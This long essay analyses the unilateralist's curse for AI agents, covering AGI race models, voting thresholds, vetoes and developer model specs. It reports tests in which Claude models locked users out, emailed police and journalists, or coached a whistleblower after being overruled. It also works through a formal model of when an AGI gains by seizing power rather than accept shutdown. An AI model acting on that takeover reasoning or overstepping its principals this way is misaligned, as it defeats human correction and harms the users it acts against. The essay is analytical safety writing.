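If agents doubt that they could stop or undo an attack, they may decide to act before anyone else does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this fear as a race between two players to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$, the AGI is safe and the winner takes a prize worth $V$. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player $D$. The two players' expected payoffs are

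$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so $D$ cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The advantage of going first is $\pi V - I$, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that $\pi$ is 80%, $I$ is 8, $D$ is 100 and the prize is worth 20. The leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10 to 35, and it widens as $D$ grows. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that does not attack can expect to survive, so a higher cost of war makes it more cautious.

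Increasing $D$, the harm from ruin, can even speed up a player that trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a player puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%. To this player, going first seems to reduce everyone's risk, which adds $0.1 \times D$ to the advantage of going first. The smallest prize for which it would deploy falls from 10 when $D$ is zero to 3.75 when $D$ is 50. Once $D$ exceeds 80, it would deploy even for a worthless prize. If both players think they are the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong. By this reasoning, a small disaster that made everyone more afraid of a large one could accelerate the race.

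The prospect of catastrophe does not deter these players, because they cannot avoid it by holding back. A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys would work better. According to the paper's calculations, it would have to equal $2D$, the combined loss of both players, to make the leader as cautious as society would want. Nobody could put up enough money to cover global ruin, as the paper acknowledges, but smaller penalties would still narrow the suicide region.

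The result depends heavily on the assumption that a rival will certainly deploy if the player waits. Let $r$ be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both players get zero. For players with equally good safeguards, the advantage of going first becomes

$$\pi V - I - (1-r)(1-\pi)D.$$

Now $D$ cancels out only when $r$ is 1. In the example with $D = 100$, the smallest prize worth racing for rises from 10 to 12.5 if the rival is 90% likely to deploy, and to 22.5 if it is 50% likely. The player that trusts itself more is also less dangerous than it first seemed. If it rates its own safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, a larger loss from ruin gives it more reason to race only when it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to deploy. Below that, a larger loss gives it more reason to wait. The paper itself cites a 2025 RAND model in which mutual restraint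 is stable before a race begins, provided the loss from ruin exceeds the first mover's gain.

More rivals make the pessimistic case more plausible. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does passes two-thirds once there are eleven. A self-confident agent that would have waited if it had one rival may rush to deploy first if it has eleven. The model leaves out the option of waiting to improve one's own safeguards, which would matter most to an agent with a comfortable lead.

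*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* conjectures that one AGI with a motive to seize power is enough to cause conflict, because its attack, or the fear of one, would force the others to react. In the paper's formal model, the AGI receives a payoff of 1 in each period, values each period at 99% of the one before, and has a 1% chance per period of being shut down by the human authority. Cooperating is then worth about 50 to the AGI and being in control about 99, so it gains from a takeover if the conflict reduces its payoff by less than about 49. The authority knows this and tries to shut it down first.

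This calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt lowers the AGI's payoff by 1 and failure gains it nothing, the AGI has a motive to try only when its chance of success is above about 52%. In the earlier example of a race against independent rivals, the leader's chance of success was 80% with one rival and 11% with ten. An AGI that would attack one rival might therefore have no reason to attack ten.

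Threatening shutdown more often can encourage a takeover instead of deterring it. If the chance of shutdown rises to 10% per period however the AGI behaves, cooperation is worth only about 9, and a success rate just above 10% is enough to make a takeover attractive. As with false alarms, punishment deters an agent only to the extent that the agent can avoid it by behaving well.

The proof also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. Suppose instead that one of twenty AGIs is hostile and the authority cannot tell which. If each cooperative AGI is worth 1 to the authority and the hostile one is worth −20, the authority should shut down any AGI that is more than 1 in 21 likely to be hostile. Each of the twenty has a 1 in 20 chance, so it should shut down all of them, which gives the nineteen cooperative ones a motive to resist. With thirty AGIs, each has only a 1 in 30 chance, so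 the authority should leave them all running, including the hostile one. If it could identify the hostile AGI, it would need to shut down only that one. There would still be some conflict, so the conjecture would still be true, but the other AGIs could carry on as before.

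## Restraint that each agent can exercise alone

A well-meaning agent can correct for its own possible misjudgement before it acts, which makes it less dangerous without any threat from others. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents should correct just enough to cancel the curse, but the principle does not specify a method. Agents that cannot talk to one another can demand stronger evidence before acting, leave the decision to one agent chosen in advance, or imagine how a vote would go.

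### Demanding stronger evidence

An agent's decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so the agent should judge the act assuming that everyone else has declined. Their refusals would be evidence that the act is worse than it looks. Companies that know about the winner's curse reason the same way when they bid less for an oil lease than they estimate it is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this should make an agent. In their example, the value $V^*$ of an act is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each agent estimates $V^*$ with an error that has the same standard deviation, and acts only if its estimate is above a shared threshold $T$. The best threshold is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for twenty.

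At the best threshold, an agent whose estimate only just reaches it should expect to gain nothing by acting:

$$E[V^* \mid \hat{V}_i = T,\ \text{all other estimates below } T] = 0.$$

In an example with two agents, one estimates the value at exactly 0.54. This estimate is no more reliable than the agent's starting assumption that the value is around 0, so the agent should lower it halfway, to 0.27. If the agent also assumes that the other's estimate was below 0.54, it should lower its own to 0.

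This caution prevents most of the harm. When twenty agents act on any positive estimate, at least one carries out an act worth −1 about 97% of the time. If they act only on estimates above 1.8, that falls to 5%, and the group still misses an act worth +1 less than 1% of the time. The tradeoff is worse for four agents. A threshold of 1 cuts their chance of carrying out the harmful act from 50% to 9%, but raises their chance of missing the good one from almost zero to 6%.

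### When everyone reasons this way

This reasoning is complicated because the other agents can follow it too. If they all decline because each supposes that the others had evidence against acting, no one can infer their evidence from their refusals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed this problem in 1998 for juries that must be unanimous to convict, where a juror's vote matters only if every other juror votes to convict. Their method also applies to agents that can each act alone.

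In a simple example, fifteen laboratories have made the same discovery, and an agent at each decides whether to publish it. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent. Each agent gets an independent signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. If every agent follows its signal, a harmful discovery stays secret only when all fifteen signals are right, which happens 1.3% of the time.

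Agents that thought about when their decision matters would not behave like this. An agent's decision to publish matters only if the other fourteen decline. If the others are following their signals, all fourteen of those signals must then be unfavourable. The agent's own favourable signal cancels one of them, and each of the remaining thirteen divides the odds that publication is good by three, leaving odds of about 1 to 1.6 million. The agent does better by staying silent, so it is not an equilibrium for every agent to follow its signal.

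Universal silence is no more stable. If the other agents would stay silent whatever their signals, their silence gives no information about whether publication is good. An agent with a favourable signal is then 75% sure that it is good, so it should publish.

There is an equilibrium in between, in which agents with favourable signals publish with some probability $s$ and agents with unfavourable signals never do. An agent then stays silent with probability $1 - 0.75s$ if publication is good and $1 - 0.25s$ if it is bad. For an agent with a favourable signal to be willing to choose at random, publishing and staying silent must look equally good to it once it supposes that the other fourteen were silent:

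$$3 \times \left(\frac{1 - 0.75s}{1 - 0.25s}\right)^{14} = 1.$$

The 3 is the weight of the agent's own signal. The solution is $s \approx 0.145$, so an agent with a favourable signal publishes about 15% of the time. The table compares this with other rules for the same fifteen agents.

| Rule | Harmful discovery gets out | Good discovery stays secret | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 98.7% | almost never | 49% |
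| Equilibrium with random choice | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One appointed agent decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Agents that reason well about their situation avoid the worst of the curse. The chance that at least one of them publishes a harmful discovery stays near 42% however many more agents join, whereas it keeps approaching 100% for agents that follow their signals. That is still a high risk. If a harmful publication is one and a half times as bad as a lost discovery, agents with favourable signals publish only 9% of the time, which lowers the chance of a harmful publication to 30% and raises the chance of losing a good discovery to 33%. A vote does much better because it uses all fifteen signals, while agents that don't communicate leave most of that information unused.

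People can do some of this reasoning. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found in 2000 that individuals in experimental juries took account of when their vote would matter, although the theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well. Hendricks and colleagues reported in 2003 that firms in federal auctions corrected well for the winner's curse, though they had many auctions to learn from.

### Letting one agent decide

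Agents can also agree in advance that only one of them may act. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately arbitrary example of a rule that the tallest decides. Because only that agent's judgement counts, the group is as likely to err as a single agent, and adding agents no longer makes an error more likely.

In the example with fifteen laboratories, this crude rule has an error rate of 25%, compared with 30% for the random equilibrium. The rule is also stable. If the appointed laboratory declines, its signal was unfavourable. Another laboratory with a favourable signal then gains nothing by breaking the rule, because the two signals cancel out.

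In the 2016 model, thresholds do slightly better than an appointed agent because estimates vary in degree, so an agent can wait for an unusually high one. When all favourable signals are equally strong, an agent cannot tell a good reason from a very good one and can only act less often.

Under this rule, the tallest agent may be biased or badly informed, and nobody checks its decision. Bostrom and colleagues also think it very unlikely that people would accept such a rule. Copies of an AI model might accept it more easily, since a developer could give each a serial number and train them all to leave certain decisions to the copy with the lowest number. The others would still need to know whether that copy was running and had considered the question.

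### Imagining a vote

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a norm that an agent should act only if it judges that most of those able to act would vote in favour. If every agent predicted the others' views correctly, the outcome would be the same as if they had voted.

An agent has to base its prediction of the majority's view on something besides its own opinion. In the fifteen-laboratory example, an agent that knew only its own favourable signal would put the chance of a favourable majority at about 75%, because its signal is probably right and most of the others' probably are too. It and every other agent with a favourable signal would then go ahead, which brings back the 49% error rate. Bostrom and colleagues accept that agents may overestimate how far others agree with them, but they expect the norm to help somewhat if the most optimistic agents realize they are unusually optimistic.

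Other agents' inaction is often the best clue to how they would vote. If forty-nine other laboratories have held the same model for a year and none has released it, most of them would presumably vote against release. A laboratory that has only just made its discovery has no such evidence.

The agent must also decide who gets an imaginary vote. A poll of those able to act may be skewed, because agents that thought the act harmful may never have developed the means to do it. For example, a laboratory that considers dangerous biology models a mistake will not have trained one. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case in which two of the three agents able to act favour the act, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They leave open whether those millions should count, but few people would defend an agent that ignored them, even if it technically followed the norm.

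### What changes with AI agents

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could follow the threshold method in practice. This doubt applies less to AI agents, because a developer can train the same disposition into every copy of a model at once, while people adopt a norm one at a time, if at all. An AI agent can also calculate thresholds more easily than a person can.

An agent can also put the question to itself several times and follow the majority of its answers. Suppose a model, at random, favours some drastic step in 1% of its answers. If a thousand copies each answer once, at least one will almost certainly act. If each copy instead answers five times and acts only when at least three answers are in favour, its chance of acting falls to about one in 100,000, and the chance that any of the thousand acts is about 1%. Repeated answering removes only errors that vary at random from one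 answer to the next. If a forged email has convinced a copy that releasing a file will save lives, all five answers will probably start from the same false belief.

The best threshold depends on how many others could act, which an AI agent seldom knows. If twenty agents each believe there are only four of them, they will use a threshold of 1 instead of 1.8, and the chance that at least one of them carries out an act worth −1 will be 37% instead of 5%.

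The agent also has to know whether the others think independently. Twenty copies that always make the same error amount to a single agent, and should act on any positive estimate. If they used the threshold for twenty independent agents, they would miss an act worth +1 about 79% of the time, instead of 16% with the single-agent threshold. The copies discussed earlier, which share a tendency but vary at random, need a threshold between the two.

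Other agents' refusals are evidence about an act only if those agents have roughly the same goals as the agent considering it. If forty-nine agents work for companies that would lose money from a release, their refusals are weak evidence about whether the release would be good for the world. An agent that cannot see the others' goals may mistake a self-interested refusal for a sound warning, or the reverse.

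Lasting dispositions are hard to train. Anthropic found that some training reduced harmful behaviour on tests that resembled the training but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits, which is risky because the model then looks safer than it is. Training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough. Claude improved more broadly when it was trained to explain why some actions are better than others, or trained on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. If the same holds for restraint, a model may need to see examples of agents that held back and also understand why the most optimistic agent is usually mistaken.

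### What developers tell their models

In their published documents on how their models should behave, Anthropic and OpenAI both ask the models to leave drastic decisions to people, which is a simpler rule than a threshold.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally puts safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, ahead of ethics when the two conflict. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough. The constitution also notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

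OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment" when it acts on its own view of a person's true wishes or of the right future for society. The model may point out what a person has overlooked, but the person decides. It must also support people who try to correct it or shut it down, and it must not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act.

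The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was blunter. It told models never to take action directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed to, and it barred them from adopting aims such as whistleblowing and vigilantism. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding what is moral for a very large number of people.

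Anthropic worries that a model's values or judgement may be faulty, and OpenAI worries about who has the right to decide. The 2016 paper gives a different reason for restraint, the unilateralist's curse, which would apply even to agents with good values and unbiased judgement, as long as there were many of them.

Deference to people also leaves a gap, which Bostrom and colleagues describe for national laws. If every nation's citizens obey their own government, the government with the most favourable view of a risky project decides for the world. Similarly, if every AI agent defers to its user, the most optimistic or most reckless user decides. Developers try to close this gap with prohibitions that no user can lift, such as OpenAI's ban on helping to make biological weapons, but these don't cover acts that nobody thought to prohibit. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision lets users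 override the previously fixed instruction to control side effects, though he passes on the view that this changes little in practice.

Models have not always held back in tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. When a scenario involved egregious wrongdoing by users, and the model had control of a computer and an instruction like "take initiative", it frequently took bold action, locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. An agent in that position has seen a few documents and may have misread them, and it cannot unsend the emails.

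Claude acted more subtly in a later test, described by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, but a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked at the evidence and rejected its concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. The decision to do so was still hers, so if Claude was wrong, one person's judgement was the remaining check before its claims reached the public. Anthropic counts coaching a human proxy among the failures it wants developers to measure, alongside altering records and hiding changes to code. Researchers built these simulations to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

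### Useful dissenters

A rule against acting alone would also have stopped some people many now admire. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how badly the war in Vietnam was going. Most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought that leaking it would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would not have leaked the history. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own principle, and concede that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks who were opposed by their contemporaries.

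An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told colleagues to wash their hands. The essay argues that society already restrains people who act alone. They risk prison, lawsuits and lost careers, feel loyalty to their friends, and find it hard to improve on common practice. In the essay's view, a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. It holds that people already understand the dangers where caution matters, as with weapons technology, so opponents of an act should argue from its specific harms.

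Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember successful dissent more easily than failed dissent. The imagined electorate could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. And even if acting alone has done more good than harm, that may be because people in the past were far too deferential for other reasons. The curse would then have happened to correct for that deference, but where those other reasons are weak, it can lead people to act alone too often.

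This last reply is strongest for AI agents, because it reverses the essay's argument. An AI agent has no career to lose and need not fear prison, so it lacks the restraints the essay relies on unless a developer builds them in. If a developer has already trained strong deference into an agent, also raising its threshold for acting may make it too timid. In the fifteen-laboratory example, even well-calibrated restraint keeps 18% of good discoveries secret.

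Ellsberg's case may also be a poor test because, as one reader of the essay points out, many of the colleagues who stayed silent had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was weak evidence that leaking was wrong, just as a company's silence is weak evidence when it would lose money by speaking. Another reader suggests that people should think independently and act together, which is close to a slogan in the 2016 paper, "comply in action, defy in thought". Independent thinking matters because a majority of fifteen is right 98% of the time only when its members reach their views separately. If acting alike led them to think alike, their vote would be no more reliable than one opinion.

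In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Suppose a researcher's software finds a molecule that might treat malaria but flags possible side effects. Many others are searching too, so whoever is most optimistic will be the one to go ahead. The researcher should still almost certainly go ahead, because a promising molecule needs years of testing before it becomes a drug, and much of that testing exists to catch side effects. Markets, courts and universities likewise depend on people who back ideas that most others reject.

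Armstrong saw more danger in three kinds of cases where no such filter exists. Rare disasters leave little data, so experts disagree widely and the most optimistic estimate lies further from the truth. Governments in the 1920s had no effective means of catching pollution, so nobody corrected the designer of leaded petrol. New technologies usually arrive before any rules for them. He expected future AI to fall into all three groups.

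His examples suggest that an agent can decide by itself how cautious to be by checking whether anyone will review its action before it takes effect. An agent that proposes a change to a program can be bold if somebody will review the change first. If the agent is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, nobody will be able to catch the mistake afterward, so it should use the threshold that fits the number of agents that could plausibly do the same.

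### Agents that do not hold back

Self-restraint binds only the agents that adopt it. A developer may leave it out of training, and someone with a model's weights can often train it away. A mistaken agent may also fail to notice that it is in a unilateralist situation.

A few such agents undo much of the benefit. If all twenty agents use the threshold of 1.8, the chance that at least one carries out the act worth −1 is 5%. The chance rises to 20% if one agent acts on any positive estimate, and to 59% if five do. The careful agents cannot make up for this by becoming more careful. Even if nineteen agents never acted, the twentieth would still go ahead 16% of the time, or 84% of the time if it also gained 2 privately from the act.

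## Choosing a rule for joint decisions

A careful agent cannot stop a careless one by holding back, but a group can stop it if no member is able to act without the group's approval. The group must then decide whether to require approval from one member, a majority or everyone.

### Five agents and one act

Take five agents whose estimates contain independent, standard normal errors, as in the 2016 model of the unilateralist's curse. Each votes for an act if it estimates the act's value as positive. If the true value is −1, each agent wrongly votes yes with probability 15.9%. If the true value is +1, each rightly votes yes with probability 84.1%. Write $p$ for the chance of a yes vote. When the group requires at least $k$ yes votes, the act goes ahead with probability

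$$\sum_{j=k}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}.$$

| Yes votes required | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any agent may act) | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| 5 (all must agree) | 0.01% | 42.2% |

A majority vote is wrong 3.1% of the time in either direction, about a fifth as often as a single agent deciding for everyone. The group could do better by averaging its estimates, which would let the harmful act through 1.3% of the time. But agents can't always share what they know. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute, as when scientists disagree about publishing a dangerous discovery.

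The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Raising the requirement from three votes to four changes the result only when exactly three agents vote yes, which is 5.3 times as likely for the good act as for the harmful one. If good and harmful acts come up equally often, the stricter rule is better when a harmful act is more than 5.3 times as bad as a missed good one. Requiring all five votes makes sense only if the harmful act is at least about 150 times as bad. Releasing a file that could start a pandemic might justify that requirement, but most joint decisions would not.

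Majority voting also limits the harm a reckless agent can do. If one of the five agents votes yes whatever the evidence, the majority approves the harmful act 12% of the time. This rises to 40% with two such agents and 100% with three.

These figures assume independent errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Models from different families had errors with a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, a majority of the five agents would approve the harmful act 12% of the time instead of 3.1%, and all five would approve it 2.4% of the time instead of 0.01%. Adding members would help little, since even an infinitely large committee would be wrong 9.8% of the time. When one model answered the same question several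 times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and a majority of three answers was hardly more accurate than one answer.

An assessor who doesn't know the correlation can still choose a sensible threshold. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the threshold according to the costs and the measured correlations reduced losses by 16% compared with always using a majority. About four-fifths of that reduction came from adjusting for the costs alone.

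### Vetoes

When all five agents must agree, they block the good act 57.8% of the time, the same rate at which the harmful act goes ahead when any one agent can act alone. Giving every agent a veto therefore reverses the curse, making the group's main error blocking good acts instead of taking harmful ones. This error becomes more likely as agents are added, and with twenty agents, at least one would veto the good act 97% of the time.

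Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this kind of spoiling with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he was not released. They also discuss vetoes in the UN Security Council. Some of these presumably serve a national interest, while others may reflect an honest difference of judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell which. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

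A veto protects whatever happens by default. When agents are deciding whether to publish a dangerous file, the default is secrecy, so a veto is a safeguard. But if an intruder is copying files from a shared network and the agents must all agree to disconnect the network, one agent can keep everyone exposed. A group may therefore want to require many agents to agree before starting something drastic, but only a few to stop it.

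Vetoes also protect agents whose interests differ from the majority's. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports games in which copies of a language model represented three groups, each copy instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative made the final offer, and all three voted on it. Twelve games in which the groups' interests conflicted were each played twice under majority voting and twice under unanimity. Majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left some group worse off than no deal. Unanimity passed only 2 of 24, both of which benefited every group. Each game included a plan that would have benefited all three groups, so unanimity prevented the harm but missed most of the possible gains.

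The voters were not to blame for those missed gains. In a later set of 60 games with another model, the representative who stood to lose always began by asking for a plan that helped everyone, but the proposer usually offered something else. In one game, the three groups would have received 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan paying 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one paying 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative vetoed it, which would have looked like obstruction to someone who saw only the vote.

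When Ali showed proposers how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 of 60 games ended in an agreement that helped everyone, up from 6. Half the plans on the menu helped everyone, so this was only about as good as choosing a plan at random. A rule that put the objector's own proposal to a vote might have done much better, but Ali did not test one.

### Agents that want different amounts

Some decisions are about how much to do. Suppose several agents share a network and any of them can tighten the filter that blocks unfamiliar traffic. Tightening it takes no effort or resources, so the agent that wants the strictest filter sets it for everyone. This agent is a free driver, like the nation that wants the most cooling in the earlier geoengineering examples.

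Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposes a voting rule for such cases. Agent $i$ has an ideal level $x_i$, and everyone has to live with the same actual level $y$. Each unit above the ideal costs an agent $\lambda$, and each unit below it costs $1-\lambda$:

$$L_i(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda\,(y - x_i) & \text{if } y \ge x_i,\\ (1-\lambda)(x_i - y) & \text{if } y < x_i. \end{cases}$$

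Under Weitzman's rule, raising the level requires approval from at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the voters, and lowering it requires approval from at least $1-\lambda$. He proved that a level survives every such vote if and only if it minimizes the total loss.

Suppose a fraction $a$ of the voters want more than the current level. A small increase reduces each of these voters' losses by $1-\lambda$ per unit and raises everyone else's by $\lambda$. The total loss therefore falls exactly when $a(1-\lambda) > (1-a)\lambda$, which simplifies to $a > \lambda$. When too much and too little are equally bad, $\lambda$ is one half and the rule is an ordinary majority vote.

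Suppose five agents have ideal levels of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and overshooting is three times as bad as undershooting, so $\lambda$ is three-quarters.

| Rule | Level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The free driver acts alone | 10 | 24.75 |
| Simple majority | 2 | 4.75 |
| Three-quarters to raise, one-quarter to lower | 1 | 4.00 |
| Any agent can veto an increase | 0 | 4.25 |

Under the three-quarters rule, the group moves from 0 to 1 because four of the five agents vote for it, and stops there because only three want to go further. Nearly all of the improvement comes from taking the decision away from the free driver, and the choice among the three voting rules matters much less. Even the veto beats a simple majority here, because overshooting is so harmful. An agent also gains nothing by exaggerating: if the free driver claimed to want 100 instead of 10, the result would still be 1.

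The theorem needs strong assumptions, as Weitzman says. Each agent's loss must grow in proportion to the distance from its ideal level, and at the same rate for every agent. Suppose the agent that wants 10 is a country facing famine, and each unit of shortfall hurts it ten times as much as it would hurt the others. The level with the lowest total loss is then 4, but the vote still settles on 1 because it gives every voter equal weight, regardless of how much each has at stake.

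Weitzman suggested a three-quarters rule for geoengineering, in a world assembly where countries vote in proportion to population. He chose the fraction somewhat arbitrarily, and said that a more cautious person might prefer four-fifths. On why a country would give up its freedom to act alone, he wrote, "I do not have a good answer to this question". In the example, joining leaves the free driver worse off by 2.25 and the other four better off by a total of 23, so they could pay it to join and still gain a great deal. Weitzman's scheme includes no payments, which he considers an advantage because countries would not first have to argue about who pays. But without payments, the free driver has little reason to sign. A company can impose a voting rule on its own AI agents, but agents belonging to rival companies would face the same difficulty as countries.

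### Whether AI agents deliberate well enough

Voting works best when each voter knows everything the group knows. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts they all held favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. In 400 trials per model, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on other Claude models. A coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

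Psychologists have used tasks like this for decades, because groups of people also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that one town can be reached by a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts rule out the bridge only when combined.

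Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30% of the time, compared with 81% for single agents that had all the information. Larger groups did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. People did somewhat better than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks, with discussion raising accuracy from 13% to 39% for people and from 1% to 23% for GPT-4.1 agents.

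The agents could reason about the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 4% of the time in ordinary discussion and 93% of the time when Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew at the start. Groups that were merely told to share everything were right 47% of the time, on a smaller set of tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 80% with a short procedure in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts, gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then summed up the evidence before voting.

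Appointing a dissenter was less dependable. Instructing one agent to disagree raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%. An operator would therefore have to test a procedure on the model it uses.

The shared facts in these tasks were chosen to mislead, so ordinary decisions should go better. But dangerous decisions may be more like the tests. If one laboratory's agent knows that a file contains a working recipe for a virus, and the other four agents know only that the file would help vaccine makers, the four will outvote the one that knows about the recipe.

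Some groups never reach a decision. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had small open models try to settle on a number between 0 and 50, where it didn't matter which number they picked. Even without a disruptive agent, only 42% of the runs ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 47% for groups of four to 33% for groups of sixteen. A single agent told to disrupt the process made agreement much rarer, but it mostly caused delay and hardly ever led the others to a bad answer. Delay is harmless when the group is considering a drastic act that it can postpone, but much worse when the group has to respond to an attack. Merely warning the larger of the two models that disruptive agents might be present also lowered its rate of agreement, from 75% to 59%.

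### Who votes and how to count copies

The easiest electorate to identify is everyone able to carry out the act. Bostrom and colleagues also consider limiting the vote to those competent to judge the act, or extending it to everyone the act would affect. An AI agent that follows its owner's instructions in effect casts its owner's vote, so a company with a thousand agents would outvote a company with ten.

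Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their creation. Among the five agents with ideal levels of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, the free driver could win a simple majority by adding four copies of itself. Under the three-quarters rule, it would need to add eleven.

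Voting rules that copies cannot exploit are hard to design. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, consider groups that choose which items on a list to adopt. They look for rules under which every outcome is possible and no voter can gain by lying or by voting again under another name. Only two kinds of rule qualify for any item, one that adopts it on a single vote and one that requires every voter's support. Extra copies are useless under both, because one voter can already adopt or block the item. The first rule produces the unilateralist's curse, and the second produces spoiling. A group that cannot tell copies from separate voters therefore has to accept one of those problems or tolerate some manipulation.

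Wagman and Conitzer (2014) show that even a small cost for each extra identity, such as a copy of an agent, avoids some of the impossibility results. A group could, for example, require proof of who owns each agent or charge a fee to register one.

Honest copies distort a vote too, because they repeat each other's mistakes. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.9 cast ten votes but count as only 1.1 independent voters by the earlier formula for effective votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) addresses this by holding a vote within each family of models and then giving each family one equal vote. This helps when some families are much larger than others and each family is right more often than not. It does not correct a mistake that most families share.

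### Agents that will not be bound

Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth also votes, but if it favors the project, it intends to go ahead even if the majority votes against it. With the errors assumed earlier, a harmful project would go ahead 17% of the time, compared with 3.1% if all five abided by the vote.

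Excluding the fifth nation from the vote would not lower that figure. If it favours the project, it will carry it out regardless of the vote. If it opposes the project, approval takes yes votes from three of the other four, whether or not the fifth nation votes. The case for excluding it rests on fairness and incentives. The other four give up some of their freedom by voting, and the fifth might agree to do the same if it could not otherwise have a say.

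Voluntary agreements sometimes hold. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists, including Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* about recombinant DNA, a new way of joining genes from different species. According to *Trust in Science*, they asked scientists to put off two types of experiment: creating self-copying pieces of DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Any capable laboratory could have gone ahead, and one accident might have affected everyone.

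The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with guidelines on how such research could proceed. At an earlier meeting there, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale had said that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, and that researchers should "accept some risk".

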